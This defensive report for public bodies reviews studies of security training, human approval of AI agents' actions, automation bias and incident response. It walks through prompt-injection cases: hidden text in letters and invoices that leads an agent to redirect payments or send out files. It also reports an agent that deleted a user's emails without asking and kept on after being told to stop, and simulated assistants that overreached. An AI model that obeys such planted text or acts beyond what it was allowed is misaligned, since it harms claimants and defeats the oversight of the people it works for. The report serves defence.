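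Staff who build or buy AI systems, such as programmers, administrators and procurement staff, need to understand why nobody can fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and how to keep an agent's permissions narrow. Buyers should also know to ask how many attempts a supplier's attack success rate is based on. A caseworker's mistake usually affects one case, while an administrator who gives an agent too many permissions exposes every case. Training that administrator for an hour may therefore do more good than training 300 caseworkers for an hour each, although no trial seems to have tested this.

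Ordinary security training rarely distinguishes between groups of staff. Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025), in *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, reviewed 29 studies and found only one that examined how to design training for particular groups. They then interviewed 16 employees and surveyed 93 at nine organisations. Personnel departments received job applications that contained malicious software, while accountants dealt with false invoices. Many employees found their training too generic and wanted short sessions every three months, built around realistic situations. These preferences do not show that such training would change how employees behave.

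### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The strongest test of security training took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses ten simulated phishing campaigns that the organisation ran on over 19,500 employees across eight months of 2023. Each employee received one fake email a month, about a subject such as a shared document, a traffic fine or a change to the dress code. Employees who clicked the link failed.

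The organisation had randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four of the groups, people who clicked saw a lesson straight away, a method known as embedded training. Depending on the group, the lesson was a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and it was either general or adapted to the email the person had just fallen for. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

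Embedded training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten emails, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with just over 12% of the trained groups. In an office of 1,000 people, the training would prevent about 17 of roughly 138 clicks on each email. The researchers estimated a relative reduction of 9.5%, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between the emails and for employees' earlier failures. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* rounds the result to "2%" without specifying whether the reduction is absolute or relative.

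The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday entitlement. On the holiday email, the trained groups did about as badly as the control group. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

Employees also had to complete a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had completed it and whether they clicked. Those who had finished the course in the past month did no better than those who were overdue to repeat it. Because the course was compulsory, there was no untrained group to compare them with, so the course may still have had a small benefit that never faded.

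Embedded training has a weak effect partly because people hardly read it. Depending on the type of lesson, between 37% and 51% of visits to the training page lasted zero seconds, and more than three-quarters lasted less than a minute. Employees completed only 24% of the lessons. They completed first lessons no more often than later ones, so boredom with repeated tests does not explain the lack of interest. The training also misses most staff, because only people who click see a lesson, and in a typical campaign about 90% don't click.

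Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later failing than those who left one unfinished. Finishing a page of tips brought no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive lesson taught people something, and that the difference did not arise only because more careful people finish lessons. But employees finished fewer than a quarter of the interactive lessons.

### The study that reported a 52% fall

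Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable result from Europe in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They sent over 13,000 test emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 companies during 2024. Anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year, and the researchers report a 52% reduction within six to eight months.

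Part of the contrast with UC San Diego Health comes from comparing a relative reduction with an absolute one. The European study's 52% is a relative reduction, and the equivalent American figure is 9.5%. In absolute terms, the failure rate fell by 4.3 percentage points in the European study and by 1.7 in the American one.

The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the European study describes no untrained group. It compares the same companies at different times, so anything else that changed during the year could have affected the result. The most obvious possibility is the difficulty of the emails, since failure rates for individual emails ranged from 0% to 36%. If UC San Diego Health had sent everyone the holiday email in January and the Outlook email in December, its failure rate would have fallen by 94% even if nobody had learned anything.

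Timing could also have affected the result. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on leave. Only 1.6% and 2.3% of recipients fell for the emails about Black Friday and a Christmas gift, which were presumably sent near the end of the year. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether those emails were unconvincing or the staff had become more careful.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, which they credit to the immediate feedback. But a similar pattern would appear if the training had no effect. Suppose each employee received ten emails and always had a 5.1% chance of falling for each one, which was the average over the year. About 78% of those who fell for at least one would then fall for only one.

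Some evidence favours training. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, as one would expect if training had helped their colleagues, but new employees also know less about what a normal company email looks like. Compulsory lessons might work better than optional ones, which few people at UC San Diego Health finished. Ho and colleagues doubt this, citing a 2024 experiment by Lain and colleagues in which making the training compulsory did not make it more effective. In the same experiment, a warning about the consequences of failing again worked as well as a lesson, so phishing training may help only by reminding people that phishing exists.

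### Whether clicking leads to more clicking

A third study, *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), examined 17 test-email campaigns that an American university ran between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 employees. Of the people who clicked on one test email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked on the first.

Much of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click, whether from habit or because of their job. Hydari and colleagues tried to remove that part and measure the combined effect of the click and the lesson that followed it. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between employees, clicking raised the chance of failing the next test by 1.4 percentage points. The increase was 7.1 points in a model that also adjusted for how each person's record affected their chance of receiving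 a lesson. The researchers treat these figures as the lower and upper bounds of the effect.

They suggest that a friendly lesson with no consequences may teach people that clicking is safe. People who spent longer on the lesson were slightly more likely to click again than those who closed it quickly. But everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better without one. Its results are compatible with those of Ho and colleagues, who compared trained and untrained clickers, because a click could make the next click more likely while the lesson removes part of that increase.

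| | Ho and colleagues | Tóth and colleagues | Hydari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Randomly chosen trained and untrained groups | The same companies at different times | People who clicked and people who didn't |
| Lesson after a click | Optional | Compulsory | Optional |
| Control for difficulty of the emails | All groups received the same emails | No untrained group received the same emails | Statistical adjustment |
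| Change in failure rate | 1.7 points lower | 4.3 points lower | 1.4 to 7.1 points higher on the next email |

The randomised trial deserves the most weight because chance alone decided who received training. A public body should expect ordinary phishing training to prevent perhaps one click in ten. For better protection, Ho and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website. The Instagram attack described earlier supports the same approach.

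### What carries over from phishing to AI

Employees in a phishing test can look for clues in the sender's address or the wording, but a caseworker who reads an AI system's draft may never see the instruction that shaped it. Training her to recognise suspicious text does little good if the text is in pale print on page three of a scanned letter and she reads only the AI system's summary.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice that an agent is working against them. The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI every day or frequently, and gave each three tasks to complete with an agent. In one task, participants chose the best job applicant with the help of an agent that had read a CV containing a hidden instruction. In another, the agent answered an email by leaking private information and then deleted the evidence. The researchers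 did not tell participants that the study was about security.

When people received only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd, including those who answered "unsure". Only 2.7% could explain what had gone wrong. The share who noticed rose to 20% with a permanent reminder beside each answer, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. The alerts also work only if software detects the suspicious output, and current detectors often miss it.

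People who said at the start that they often checked AI output noticed no more than those who said they rarely did. Technical specialists did slightly worse than other participants, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues found that some people trusted the agent more after seeing security warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

The study suggests that telling operators to "be careful" will achieve little, and that they need checks they can do quickly. Interrupting alerts raised the share of participants who noticed a problem from 6% to 40% when the agent was writing a cover letter, which is quick to check, but only from 9% to 15% when it was handling email. These participants had received no training, so the study doesn't show that training would fail.

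The benefits office could make checking easier by showing caseworkers the plain text that the model received from the scanner, where the pale paragraph would appear in ordinary black type. Training could give caseworkers a short routine, such as reading that text before accepting any change to a payment.

Lessons about unapproved tools should carry over more easily, because an employee who pastes a file into a chatbot does so knowingly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees said they regularly used AI at work. Most of them used free public tools, 44% admitted breaking their organisation's rules and 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI.

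The concealment suggests that many employees already suspect they are doing something wrong, so giving them an approved tool may do more than explaining the rules again. In interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), people who work in critical infrastructure described such tools as a practical way to reduce unapproved use without making staff less productive. Their organisations combined the tools with training and tried not to be heavy-handed. The interviews record opinions, not measured changes in unapproved use.

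### Trials of training about AI

Very few trials have tested AI-security training directly. The closest is *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025), a small experiment by an independent researcher. It randomly assigned 151 American adults to one of two three-minute lessons. One lesson told them to think about a problem before consulting AI and to check important answers against an independent source. The other covered ordinary security subjects such as passwords and backups. Everyone then took the same 18-question test on situations involving AI.

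The people who had the AI lesson scored 65.3%, compared with 57.4% for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the test followed immediately and was built around the principles the lesson had just taught. The gains were largest on questions about ethics and verifying information. On questions about spotting threats, such as emails written by AI, the groups scored 62.0% and 57.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

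Phishing research gives good reason to doubt that better test scores lead to safer work. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which security quiz scores rose after training but fell back to their old level within four or five months, and another in which the gain disappeared after one month. In their own trial, training had only a small effect on how people responded to test phishing emails on a working day.

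General lessons about AI may not improve security either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by playing one scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale, but no better on its items about recognising persuasion by AI. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) found signs that personnel managers who knew a lot about AI overestimated how well they understood a recruitment system's recommendations. Some public bodies have a legal duty to give their staff AI literacy, but a course that meets this duty could still leave staff easy to deceive.

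Other projects have tried teaching through experience. *TrainShield* (2026) describes a browser extension that gives a short lesson when its user does something risky. Its 18 testers rated it well, but the study had no comparison group. *Cracking Aegis* (2025) describes a game about weaknesses in privacy protection, again without a comparison group. Li and colleagues propose using their simulated tasks as a "security flight simulator". Over 90% of their participants who noticed an attack after seeing reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future, but nobody tested whether they were.

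A public body could run a better trial with little extra work. It would train a randomly chosen half of its operators, put harmless test letters into everyone's queue over several months and count how many people in each half reported them. The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. An office with 300 caseworkers could not measure an effect that small, but a dozen or more councils that shared the same letters and lessons could.

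### Staff reports as a source of detection

Training may be more useful for getting people to report problems than for making each person hard to fool. One report can protect a whole office, so not everybody needs to be alert. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported only 5.6% of the test emails. If a malicious email reaches 100 people and each independently has a 5.6% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99.7%. If the report arrives before anybody clicks, the office can delete the email from the other inboxes in time.

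The same reasoning applies to manipulated AI systems. Suppose a poisoned page on the staff wiki spoils the drafts of 20 caseworkers. If each has an 8.6% chance of noticing, the rate Li and colleagues measured, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. If a thief sends one letter to one caseworker, the chance is only 8.6%. Staff reports are therefore more likely to reveal attacks that affect many people than attacks aimed at one case.

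Noticing a suspicious email helps only if the person reports it. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had reported one test email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. Some of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the content of the lesson seemed to matter too. When people received a basic lesson, clicking on one email raised their chance of clicking on the next by about 6 percentage points. The increase almost disappeared when the lesson explained why they had fallen for the email and how to report one. The university did not assign the lessons at random, so something else may have caused part of the improvement.

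Operators also need to know that odd behaviour is worth reporting even when they can't explain it, since few participants in the study by Li and colleagues could explain it. A caseworker might report that a summary left out an eviction notice, or that the agent asked to open a second claimant's file. She should include the task's reference number and leave the draft unchanged, so that an analyst can find the letter and the agent's actions in the log. A "report" button beside each draft could attach these details automatically.

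Punishment could discourage people from reporting mistakes. After years of repeated clicking, the security team at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied wanted stiffer penalties. Penalties might make people more careful, as the warnings in the experiment by Lain and colleagues did. But a caseworker who expects a reprimand for pasting a file into a chatbot has a reason to keep quiet, and if they do, the office can't warn the claimant. UC San Diego Health told its employees that their results would not affect their jobs, and a public body could promise something similar to anyone who reports a mistake promptly.

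More reports also take more time to check. If 300 caseworkers each send one report a week and each report takes ten minutes to check, the checks take 50 hours a week. AI may be able to help. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those who didn't, and their verdicts were more accurate. They also did not simply accept the agent's verdict when it labelled an email malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. A public body would need to give such an agent very narrow permissions, because it reads the most suspicious text the office receives.

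### Practising the work by hand

An office that uses an AI system for years may lose the ability to work without it. Suppose the benefits office's system handles every change of rent, and a fifth of the caseworkers leave each year and are replaced by new recruits. After three years, about half of the team will never have assessed a rent change by hand. The rest will be out of practice, and the rules may have changed since they last applied them.

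Losing casework skills is an obvious problem when the AI system is unavailable, as when US agencies lost access to Claude at short notice. It also weakens everyday checks on the system, because a caseworker who can't work out a claimant's housing costs herself is less likely to notice when a draft gets them wrong. How quickly caseworkers lose such skills is uncertain. Staff forget security lessons within months, but skills built up over years of casework probably last longer.

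The office can maintain those skills by initially withholding the AI system's draft for a random sample of letters. The caseworker reads the original letter, reaches her own decision and then opens the draft to compare. If 500 letters a day report a new rent, a sample of one in 50 is ten letters. At five extra minutes each, the practice takes 50 minutes of staff time a day.

The comparison also tests the AI system. Over 250 working days, caseworkers would compare 2,500 drafts with their own decisions. If the system made a serious mistake in 1% of its drafts, they could find about 25, including some that looked normal. Random samples are much less useful against a single forged letter, which would have only a 2% chance of being picked.

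A longer exercise, with the system switched off for a day, would show how much work the office can do by hand. If each caseworker can answer 40 messages a day, the office would need 250 caseworkers to answer the 10,000 that arrive daily. An office with 100 caseworkers would fall 6,000 messages further behind every day, so it needs to decide in advance which claimants to help first.

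## Human approval of an AI system's actions

Human approval is a control in which an AI system proposes an action and a person allows or refuses it before it happens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common safeguard for agents. When the model requests a tool, ordinary software holds the request, shows it to a caseworker and runs the tool only if she agrees.

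The software has to enforce the pause for human approval, because the model may not follow an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting emails from her real inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop.

### What the approver needs

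Suppose the benefits office keeps its original agent but requires a caseworker to approve every change of bank details. A thief's hidden paragraph leads the agent to propose such a change, and the caseworker sees a prompt to approve it.

The caseworker needs to see what the agent will actually do. If the agent writes the approval prompt, the thief's paragraph can influence that description too, and she may see "update contact details" instead of a change of account. The software should therefore build the prompt from the tool request itself, showing the case number and the old and new accounts. It also has to carry out exactly what she approved. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the executed action differs from the approved one, and recommend a new check whenever the details change after the review.

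The operator approving an action also needs to understand its consequence. For example, an account number is little help unless they know that the request came from a paragraph in faint print in a letter otherwise about rent. They won't have time to find that out if forty other approval prompts are waiting.

Finally, the operator must be able to refuse an action easily. If refusing means filling in a form and explaining the delay to her manager, approving is the easier choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

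Even people with enough time often miss manipulation. In the study by Li and colleagues described earlier, few people noticed that an agent was working against them, and only 24% of those given just a general warning remembered noticing the warning. Many concentrated on finishing the task. Some checked the agent's first few results and trusted the rest. Participants rated a medical report as the most dangerous of the nine tasks, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it.

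People who thought the agent's output didn't match their expectations noticed 24% of attacks, compared with 7% for everyone else. Part of this difference may exist because noticing an attack made the output seem wrong. But the result still suggests that a caseworker should read the letter before she sees the agent's proposal, so that she has an expectation to compare it with.

### What people approved when an agent overreached

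In August 2026, Yan ran a preregistered experiment to measure how often people approve actions they never asked for. 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. With no attacker involved, the assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

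One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model reviewed the actions first, let eight necessary ones through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the person. Before the day began, the remaining 35 people set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

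| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions shown | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 238 | 96 (40.3%) |
| Model reviews first | 10 | 308 | 142 (46.1%) |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 on average | 199 | 133 (66.8%) |

Yan warns against concluding from these rates that writing rules made people approve more. The first two groups saw all seven overreaching actions, while people in the third saw only those that their own rules had marked "ask". People who chose "never" for private information blocked those actions without a prompt, so the 66.8% doesn't reflect their caution.

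A fairer comparison includes every overreaching action, even those the rules allowed or blocked automatically. By that measure, 60% went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group where people were asked to approve each action. The gap remained after statistical adjustment. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them. The rules-based design as a whole therefore protected people less, although the experiment can't show which part of it was responsible.

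Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without obstructing any of the day's tasks, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" instead. Prompts later presented participants with 56 overreaching actions that they had said beforehand they never wanted, and they approved 24 of them. All three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

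The 40% figure is a poor estimate of how many thefts a caseworker would approve. Of the 34 people who saw every action, 30 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them may have welcomed it. Without that call, the three approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. No real money or data was at stake either. But the prompts described each action in plain language, which gave participants more help than many real prompts would. The results are a reason for a public body to set its own "never" rules for the clearest cases, so that each caseworker doesn't have to decide them under pressure.

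### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A person can read an approval prompt carefully and still miss harm that depends on earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks suppliers' invoices and is allowed to send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the prompt shows that the action breaks the user's rule.

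In one study, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which were harmful. The researchers split the volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed the groups different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
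| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version quotes the user's restriction and then states, just above the buttons, that the attachment was created from the full invoices and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records that statement is based on.

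Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence in either form. Stating the consequence had an uncertain advantage over showing a log, at 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It had no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where each group approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

Better-informed reviewers also refused slightly more legitimate requests. At the rates in the table, caseworkers in a benefits office with 100 genuine changes of bank details a day would wrongly refuse about 8 of them with the short description and 14 with the consequence view. Some of those claimants might miss a payment. The rates for a real office could be quite different, because half of the requests in the study were harmful, which gave reviewers good reason to be suspicious.

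The consequence statement depends on software that tracks which files the agent made from which sources. In separate tests, Hossain and colleagues let this software block actions by itself. Harmful actions went ahead in 6 of 120 attacks on one agent, down from 52, and the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The software can therefore stop many of these attacks before anybody sees an approval prompt, and people can decide the cases where its records are incomplete.

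But the software misses some harm. It detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps, and only 64% when parts of the record were missing. A caseworker who reads a confidently worded but wrong summary may be worse off than one who has no summary and opens the letter. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers notice a wrong summary, but they consider such a test a necessary next step.

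### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose each reviewer approves 40% of bad actions and judges independently of the others. If two reviewers must both approve an action, 16% of bad actions get through (0.4 × 0.4). Requiring a third approval reduces that to 6.4%.

Multiplying two reviewers' error rates underestimates how many bad actions both will approve if they rely on the same misleading summaries. Suppose that 40% of bad actions come with a summary that would fool anybody and the rest are obvious. Each reviewer then approves 40% of bad actions, and both approve the same 40%. In a milder case, half of the bad actions have a misleading summary. Each reviewer approves 70% of these and 10% of the others, which still averages 40%. Both approve 25% of bad actions, rather than the 16% that multiplication gives, even if they never speak to each other.

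The office can make the reviews more independent by giving each reviewer different evidence. One caseworker could compare the proposal with the original letter while a colleague phones the claimant on the number already on file. The colleague could catch the theft even if the first caseworker missed the pale paragraph. But the colleague may not bother to phone if they can see that the first caseworker has already approved the proposal.

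ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. But agents built on the same model and reading the same letter are likely to be misled together.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules, and 94 of them also saw a chatbot's suggestions, some of which were deliberately wrong.

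Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion were roughly half as accurate as those without a chatbot, whose accuracy was 38%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, although only four easy questions contributed to that result. Caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy. They spent about as long on each question as colleagues without suggestions, so there was little sign of extra checking.

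But the chatbot helped overall, and caseworkers sometimes trusted it too little. On hard questions, those who saw only correct suggestions still scored just 65%. An office that responds to automation bias by telling staff to distrust the system could therefore lose many correct answers.

Reviewers can also correct errors less when they believe an AI made them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 that was deliberately wrong. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave corrected marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. The label made no clear difference when the mark was too generous. Every teacher had a list showing which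 answers were right, so lack of information doesn't explain the result. If benefits staff behave similarly, claimants whom the system has treated too severely will lose most.

The strength of the bias depends on who is deciding. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public did identification tasks with advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong on easy tasks, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after allowing for differences such as age and trust in AI.

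Studies of officials doing their own jobs give a more favourable picture. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 child protection cases in which an algorithm helped staff choose which reports to investigate. The staff did not follow it mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, found that child welfare workers seldom changed a decision to match a risk score. The workers said that the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and had too little information about the family's situation.

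The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used online workers or tasks unrelated to the participants' jobs. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did familiar work.

The child protection results are good evidence that officials can use an algorithm and still use their own judgement, but weaker evidence that they can do so when a prompt asks them to approve an AI agent's action. A child protection worker often knows things about a family that the algorithm does not, whereas a caseworker approving an agent's action may know only what the prompt shows her. Also, none of these algorithms was under an attacker's control.

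People who have information separate from the AI's may still combine the two poorly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that extra information about the patient improved radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not improve it on average. The radiologists gave those predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence. A caseworker would make the second mistake if she read an AI summary of a letter, found that it matched the agent's proposal and counted the match as independent confirmation.

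### Approval fatigue and the choice of what to ask about

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering too many prompts. Michael and Roesner note that people often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. In their tests of commercial agents, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and users could not give approval in advance.

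Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from older research on cookie notices, phone permissions and security warnings. Participants finished in about 11 minutes in Yan's experiment and about 20 minutes in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, so neither experiment tested the effects of months of prompts. Reducing the number of prompts did not make people stricter in Yan's experiment, where the group with 10 prompts approved slightly more overreaching actions than the group with 18. The main measured benefit of fewer prompts was a small saving of time.

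Suppose each of the benefits office's 10,000 daily messages leads to one prompt, and one of those messages is malicious. A caseworker who answers 100 prompts a day would see a prompt triggered by a malicious message about once every 100 working days, after approving some 10,000 harmless actions. If each prompt takes 33 seconds, the median for the consequence view, answering them all would take 92 hours of staff time a day.

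If the office asks for approval only for changes of bank details, about 100 a day, answering the prompts takes 55 minutes. If the malicious message is meant to redirect a payment, it is now one prompt in 100. The office could spend five minutes on each prompt, or just over eight hours in total, which would leave time to open the letter and phone some of the claimants. For the other 9,900 messages, the office would rely on narrow permissions and monitoring.

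ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify an AI system's actions by their likely impact and by how easily staff can reverse them, and to require human approval where a mistake could have serious consequences. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also recommend that software hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since an attacker may be trying to remove evidence.

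For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This might work for moving a claimant's appointment, provided somebody is watching the screen. It would be a bad choice for changing bank details, because a thief may have withdrawn the money before anyone undoes the change.

The agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. Text that causes a model to redirect a payment could also cause it to treat the change as routine and skip approval. But the agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Both recommendations can be followed if the agent can add an approval step but never remove one. The agencies also advise testing regularly whether an agent can get around its approval steps.

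### Responsibility for approved actions

Approval may be worth keeping even where it catches few attacks, because it identifies a person who is accountable for the decision. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe several agents that together approve a payment or update a record, leaving nobody able to tell which step caused an error. An approval record shows who allowed the action, when, and on what information. A claimant whose money has gone missing can then get an explanation from somebody with the authority to investigate. Accountability might also make people check more carefully, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with how accountable people are.

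Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that a person may remain responsible on paper while relying too heavily on a machine in practice. A caseworker who has 16 seconds for each prompt and cannot see the letter is unlikely to catch the thief. If the office blames her for the lost payment, the manager who set her workload and the designer who left the letter off the screen may escape scrutiny.

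This objection is strong against making the approver responsible for everything, but weaker against keeping a record of approvals. The agencies recommend assigning responsibility for errors clearly, and an office can divide it. The caseworker can answer for what she did with the evidence on her screen, and a named manager can answer for which actions need approval, what the prompt shows and how long staff have to decide. The office should therefore store a copy of each prompt with the decision. If the pale paragraph is missing from the copy, the manager has to explain why it never appeared on her screen.

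## Stopping an incident, telling those affected and restoring service

When the analyst in the benefits office confirms that the agent redirected a claimant's payments to a thief, nobody yet knows how many other cases it has changed. Staff have to stop the agent, preserve the evidence, reverse the damage, warn people and restore the service while 10,000 messages a day keep arriving.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

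The analyst should have the authority to suspend the agent without waiting for a manager, because the next payment may go to the thief in the meantime. If she suspends it by mistake, an hour's pause delays about 420 messages, which the agent can answer later.

After staff stop the model, tool requests may still be waiting in a queue, and a change that the agent made that morning may already be in that night's payment file. Staff should therefore also block new tasks, cancel the queue and hold any payment to an account that the agent entered recently. Holding every payment would protect better against theft, but it would leave thousands of claimants without money.

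Next, staff revoke the agent's credentials (its passwords and digital keys). NCSC-IE warns that compromised agents can move from one system to another, so staff need to replace every key the agent could read, including those it had no reason to use. They also need to end open sessions, because some systems keep a user logged in after a password change.

Before wiping the server and reinstalling everything, which would destroy evidence, staff should copy the logs, the agent's memory, its standing instructions, its permissions and the documents it could retrieve. They should also record the exact version of the model. The supplier may replace that version within weeks, and investigators could then no longer test how it responds to the thief's letter. The supplier may also have logs that it deletes on a schedule, so the office should ask it on the first day to keep them.

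### Finding and reversing false decisions

After an ordinary data theft, investigators mainly need to know which files were taken. An attack on an agent leaves false decisions mixed with genuine ones in the same database, under the same account. In the earlier example of a thief who went unnoticed for 20 working days, the database would contain 100 fraudulent changes among 2,000 changes of bank details. Restoring a backup from before the attack would undo the fraudulent changes, but also the 1,900 genuine ones, and would send money to accounts that claimants have closed.

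Staff therefore have to reverse the false changes one at a time and follow each one to its consequences.

| What the agent did | What may have followed | How staff can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | A missed payment and late rent | Restore the old account, pay again and write to the landlord |
| Entered a false rent | Months of wrong payments, then a demand for repayment | Recalculate from the original evidence and cancel the demand |
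| Left an eviction notice out of a summary | Nobody helped in time | Reread the original letter and contact the claimant |
| Sent a reply to a thief | The thief knows where the claimant lives | Warn her and help her stay safe, since nobody can undo the disclosure |
| Saved a false note to memory | Later tasks relied on it | Delete the note and check every task that used it |

Some of these decisions will be recorded under a caseworker's name. If she refused a claim after reading a false summary from the agent, a search for the agent's own changes will miss the case. The office has to search for every decision in which the agent supplied text, which is possible only if the logs link that text to the decision that followed.

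An AI system might have used a poisoned page on the staff wiki in 5,000 decisions without getting all of them wrong. Staff could redo a random sample of 300. If they find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. But even at that rate, up to 50 of the 5,000 decisions could be wrong. That many errors may be acceptable in replies about opening hours, but the office should recheck every refusal of benefit.

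### When the model itself is poisoned

A supplier can't patch a poisoned model the way it patches ordinary software. The office can return to an earlier version if the developer trained it before the poisoned data was introduced. Otherwise, it has to switch to another model or wait for the developer to retrain this one. Each of these options changes how the system behaves, so staff have to repeat their tests.

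Replacing the poisoned model doesn't correct the decisions already made with it. Suppose it read 20,000 letters about rent. Checking them all by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 3,300 hours. Staff could instead run the letters through an unrelated model and check only those on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 3%, that leaves 600 letters, which would take 100 hours. The comparison will miss any letter that both models misread in the same way, so staff should also check a random sample of the rest.

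### Whom to tell, and when

The office needs to tell the claimants whose money or data the attack affected, their banks, the supplier and any other body that received false information from the agent. It may also have to tell the police and the national cyber security agency. The next section covers the deadlines that the law sets.

It helps to give notice in stages. A claimant whose payment has gone missing needs to know today that the office will pay her again and whom to call, but she can wait a month for an explanation of prompt injection. An early notice also helps the investigation, because claimants can point out false changes that staff haven't found.

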